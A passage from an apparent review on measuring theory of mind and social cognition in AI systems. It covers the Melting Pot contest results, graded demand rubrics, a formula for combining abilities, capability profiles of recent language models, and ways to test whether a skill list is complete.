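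High-scoring entries did not consistently have high prosocial abilities. They had higher estimates for some abilities, but some lower-scoring entries did better on reciprocity, conventions and newcomers. Estimates for teaching, forgiveness and time pressure hardly differed between entries, possibly because few scenarios required these abilities.

High scorers differed most clearly in having a higher base chance, meaning they did better where the prosocial demands were absent. The contest's organisers reported that the winner used hand-written rules for each world. Tešić and colleagues think other leading entries may also have specialised in situations where cooperation gained them little.

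The hand-written rules are good evidence for this in the winner's case, but the base chance is weaker evidence about the other entries. In a scenario with one demand, the product includes the base chance six times and the relevant ability only once, so an entry with a high average score was likely to have a high base chance whatever its strategy. It may also just have been better at ordinary parts of the tasks, such as moving around and collecting things. It is safer to conclude that a high contest score is not evidence of high prosocial ability.

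### Grading tasks from 0 to 5

If a demand is marked only as present or absent, a simple guess about what someone wants gets the same mark as a long chain of reasoning about who believes what. Zhou, Pacchiardi and colleagues (2025), in *General Scales Unlock AI Evaluation with Explanatory and Predictive Power*, introduced graded scales, each a written rubric with examples that describes the demand at each level from 0 (none) to 5 or more. Zhou and colleagues suggest that the Sally-Anne task might be level 4 for modelling other minds and level 0 for reasoning about quantities.

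To match AI systems to workplace tasks, Prunty and colleagues wrote a new set of rubrics in 2026 for 18 capabilities, including theory of mind, planning, language and several kinds of memory. In their theory-of-mind rubric, solving a Sudoku alone is level 0, and recognising that someone cracking a coconut with a rock wants the food inside is level 1. Level 5 is for demands that only a small minority of people could meet.

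Two language models, GPT-4o and Gemini 3 Flash, rated about 19,500 questions from 22 benchmarks. Their ratings agreed most closely for theory of mind, with a rank correlation of 0.81, and were within one level of each other on 88% of questions. Prunty and colleagues dropped two capabilities, attention and remembering to carry out a plan, because the ratings agreed so poorly.

Two language models may agree because they make the same mistakes. Zhou and colleagues compared GPT-4o's ratings on their own rubrics with a consensus of five people and found close agreement. This is reassuring but doesn't directly validate the newer rubrics. Prunty and colleagues also point out that an AI system may solve a task differently from a person. A person may need theory of mind to answer a question that a language model can answer by pattern matching alone.

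#### Merging capabilities

Questions that demanded a lot of one capability often demanded a lot of others too, as in the example with the rooms. Prunty and colleagues therefore merged capabilities whose demands tended to rise together, which reduced the remaining 16 to eight groups. One group, which they called social cognition, combines theory of mind, empathy and perceiving emotions.

Merging capabilities makes the estimates more stable, but theory of mind no longer has a level of its own. Prunty and colleagues say that merged capabilities can still be conceptually distinct. An agent that reasons well about beliefs and badly about feelings would get a single number for both, and separating them would take more questions that require only one of the two skills.

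#### Combining several abilities

The formula also has to specify what happens when a question demands several abilities. They could compensate for one another, or the weakest could limit the result. For each ability, Prunty and colleagues calculate a margin $m_k$, the agent's level minus the question's demand, and combine the margins for the $K$ abilities that the question requires:

$$z = \alpha - \frac{1}{\tau} \log\left(\frac{1}{K} \sum_{k=1}^{K} e^{-\tau m_k}\right)$$

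The chance of success is $1/(1+e^{-z})$. The intercept $\alpha$ shifts every chance up or down, and $\tau$ controls how much the weakest ability matters. Suppose $\alpha$ is 0 and an agent is two levels above the demand on language but two below it on social cognition. Its chance of success is 50% if the abilities compensate fully ($\tau$ near 0), 21% if $\tau = 1$, and 12% if only the weaker ability counts.

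Prunty and colleagues tested whether they could recover known abilities by simulating 20 agents and estimating the agents' levels from the simulated answers. With $\tau = 1$, the correlation between true and estimated levels was 0.84 on average and 0.82 for social cognition.

They found another case in which different agents produce the same scores. Raising all of an agent's abilities by one level and lowering $\alpha$ by one leaves every prediction unchanged. When each agent had its own $\alpha$, the method recovered relative strengths well, but the correlation for overall level was only 0.12. Using the same $\alpha$ for all agents raised it to 0.98. The levels are therefore meaningful only relative to those of other agents in the same analysis.

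Prunty and colleagues acknowledge that they used the same formula to generate the simulated answers and to analyse them, so the simulation's good results don't show that real AI systems combine abilities as the formula assumes. They chose $\tau = 1$ because it made the simulated abilities easier to recover, which isn't evidence that this value is right for real systems.

#### What the profiles showed

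Prunty and colleagues then profiled six systems from Google and OpenAI, including Gemini 3.1 Pro and GPT-5-nano. The systems had similar relative strengths and weaknesses. On average, social cognition was the second-highest of the eight groups, well behind memory for facts and about level with language. Planning, reasoning about how objects and actions cause results, and keeping track of things out of sight were the lowest.

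This result is useful evidence about answering questions but weak evidence about acting among others. The benchmarks are text-based, and many of the social ones consist of questions about characters in stories or conversations, so the estimate mostly reflects literal theory of mind. Demanding social questions were also rare. Social cognition was relevant to 42% of the questions, but 92% of those were at level 1 or 2 and none was at level 5.

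Nobody seems to have rated the SocialAI environments with these rubrics. Doing so would take little effort, but it would not change the spread of the marks. Someone would still have to add versions of the environments that demand less of one skill and the same amount of the others.

### Whether theory of mind is one ability in people

A single scale for theory of mind makes most sense if people who do well on one theory-of-mind task tend to do well on others. For *Minimal coherence among varied theory of mind measures in childhood and adulthood* (2019), Warnell and Redcay gave several tasks to children and adults and found little relationship between the scores.

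One explanation is that the tasks measure different abilities. *What Do Theory-of-Mind Tasks Actually Measure?* (2020) implies that one test can be passed by recognising facial expressions while another requires reasoning about a false belief. If so, there is little reason to expect the scores to match.

Another explanation is that the tests are imprecise. Reliability is how consistently a test ranks the same people, from 0 to 1. If two abilities have a true correlation of $r$, and the tests have reliabilities $a$ and $b$, the expected correlation between scores is

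$$r_{observed} = r \sqrt{ab}$$

If two skills correlate at 0.7 and the test for each has a reliability of 0.5, the scores would correlate at only 0.35. Tests that are too easy also weaken correlations. Nearly all adults pass the Sally-Anne task, so their scores vary too little to correlate strongly with anything.

Weak correlations in people therefore cast doubt on a single scale but don't refute it. They are even less conclusive about AI systems, in which abilities that are separate in people might improve together, or the reverse. Correlations among AI systems are also unstable, because they depend on which systems are included. Zhou and colleagues note that two studies a few months apart found different underlying factors in language models. This is one reason they rate demands directly.

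The human results suggest that an estimate of skill may not apply beyond the kind of task used to measure it. A high estimate of social cognition based on questions about stories might not predict how well a system follows a partner's gaze or notices that a guide is lying, even if all three skills are classified as social cognition.

### Can a bad list be caught?

The most serious objection to capability profiles is that they can only contain abilities that someone listed. If the real cause of a failure is not listed, the method will attribute the failure to something else that tends to occur with that cause.

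In the 2021 SocialAI results for TalkItOut without the liar, for example, the agent without an exploration bonus chose doors at random, while the agent with one almost always left by the right door. None of the eight listed skills describes that difference. An analysis based on those skills could still give the agent without the bonus a profile with a low level for inferring intent. The plausible ranges for its skill levels might even be narrow, because they are calculated on the assumption that the list is correct.

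The best reply is to predict scores on new tests, which is step 5 of the procedure and can refute a bad list. If the list leaves out something important, an agent's estimated abilities should fail to predict its scores on tests where the missing factor changes.

Zhou and colleagues did this with 15 language models and 16,108 questions from 20 benchmarks. They trained a program to predict from the demand ratings whether a model would answer each question correctly. They measured how often the program gave a higher probability of success to a question answered correctly than to one answered wrongly, so guessing would score 0.5. It scored 0.84 on new questions from familiar tasks, 0.81 on new tasks and 0.75 on entirely new benchmarks.

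A language model trained to make the same predictions from the question text also scored 0.84 on familiar tasks, but it scored 0.79 on new tasks and much lower on new benchmarks. The demand ratings therefore captured information that carries over to new tasks and benchmarks, which would be surprising if the list of demands were arbitrary.

However, this success provides little support for the social part of the list. Only about 300 of the questions, or 2%, required any modelling of other minds. Replacing the ratings for that skill with random numbers would probably hardly change the overall accuracy of the predictions. The predictions also used features that are not abilities, such as how long a question takes and how easy it is to guess the answer.

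Good predictions can't confirm that the abilities are named correctly either. In the Melting Pot contest, the demands "time pressure" and "ostracism" always occurred together, so replacing the first name with the second throughout would not change any prediction. Testing predictions can show that a list leaves out something important, but choosing between two names requires a test in which one demand occurs without the other.

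A more direct check would be to predict scores on unseen social tests with and without the theory-of-mind ratings. If the predictions were equally accurate without the ratings, there would be no reason to keep that entry, at least for those tests. Shuffling the ratings among the questions would be a useful control, since it should remove any real contribution they make to the predictions.

Researchers could also look for tests on which two skill lists predict different scores. Suppose one list has a single entry for inferring intentions, while another separates helpful intentions from deceptive ones. Both could fit an agent's scores with helpful partners equally well. Researchers could then test the agent in two two-door rooms that require the same amount of planning, one with an honest guide and one with a guide who has a visible reason to lie. If the raters give both rooms the same demand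 for inferring intentions, the shorter list predicts similar scores. If the agent did well with the honest guide but no better than chance with the lying one, that would count against the shorter list.
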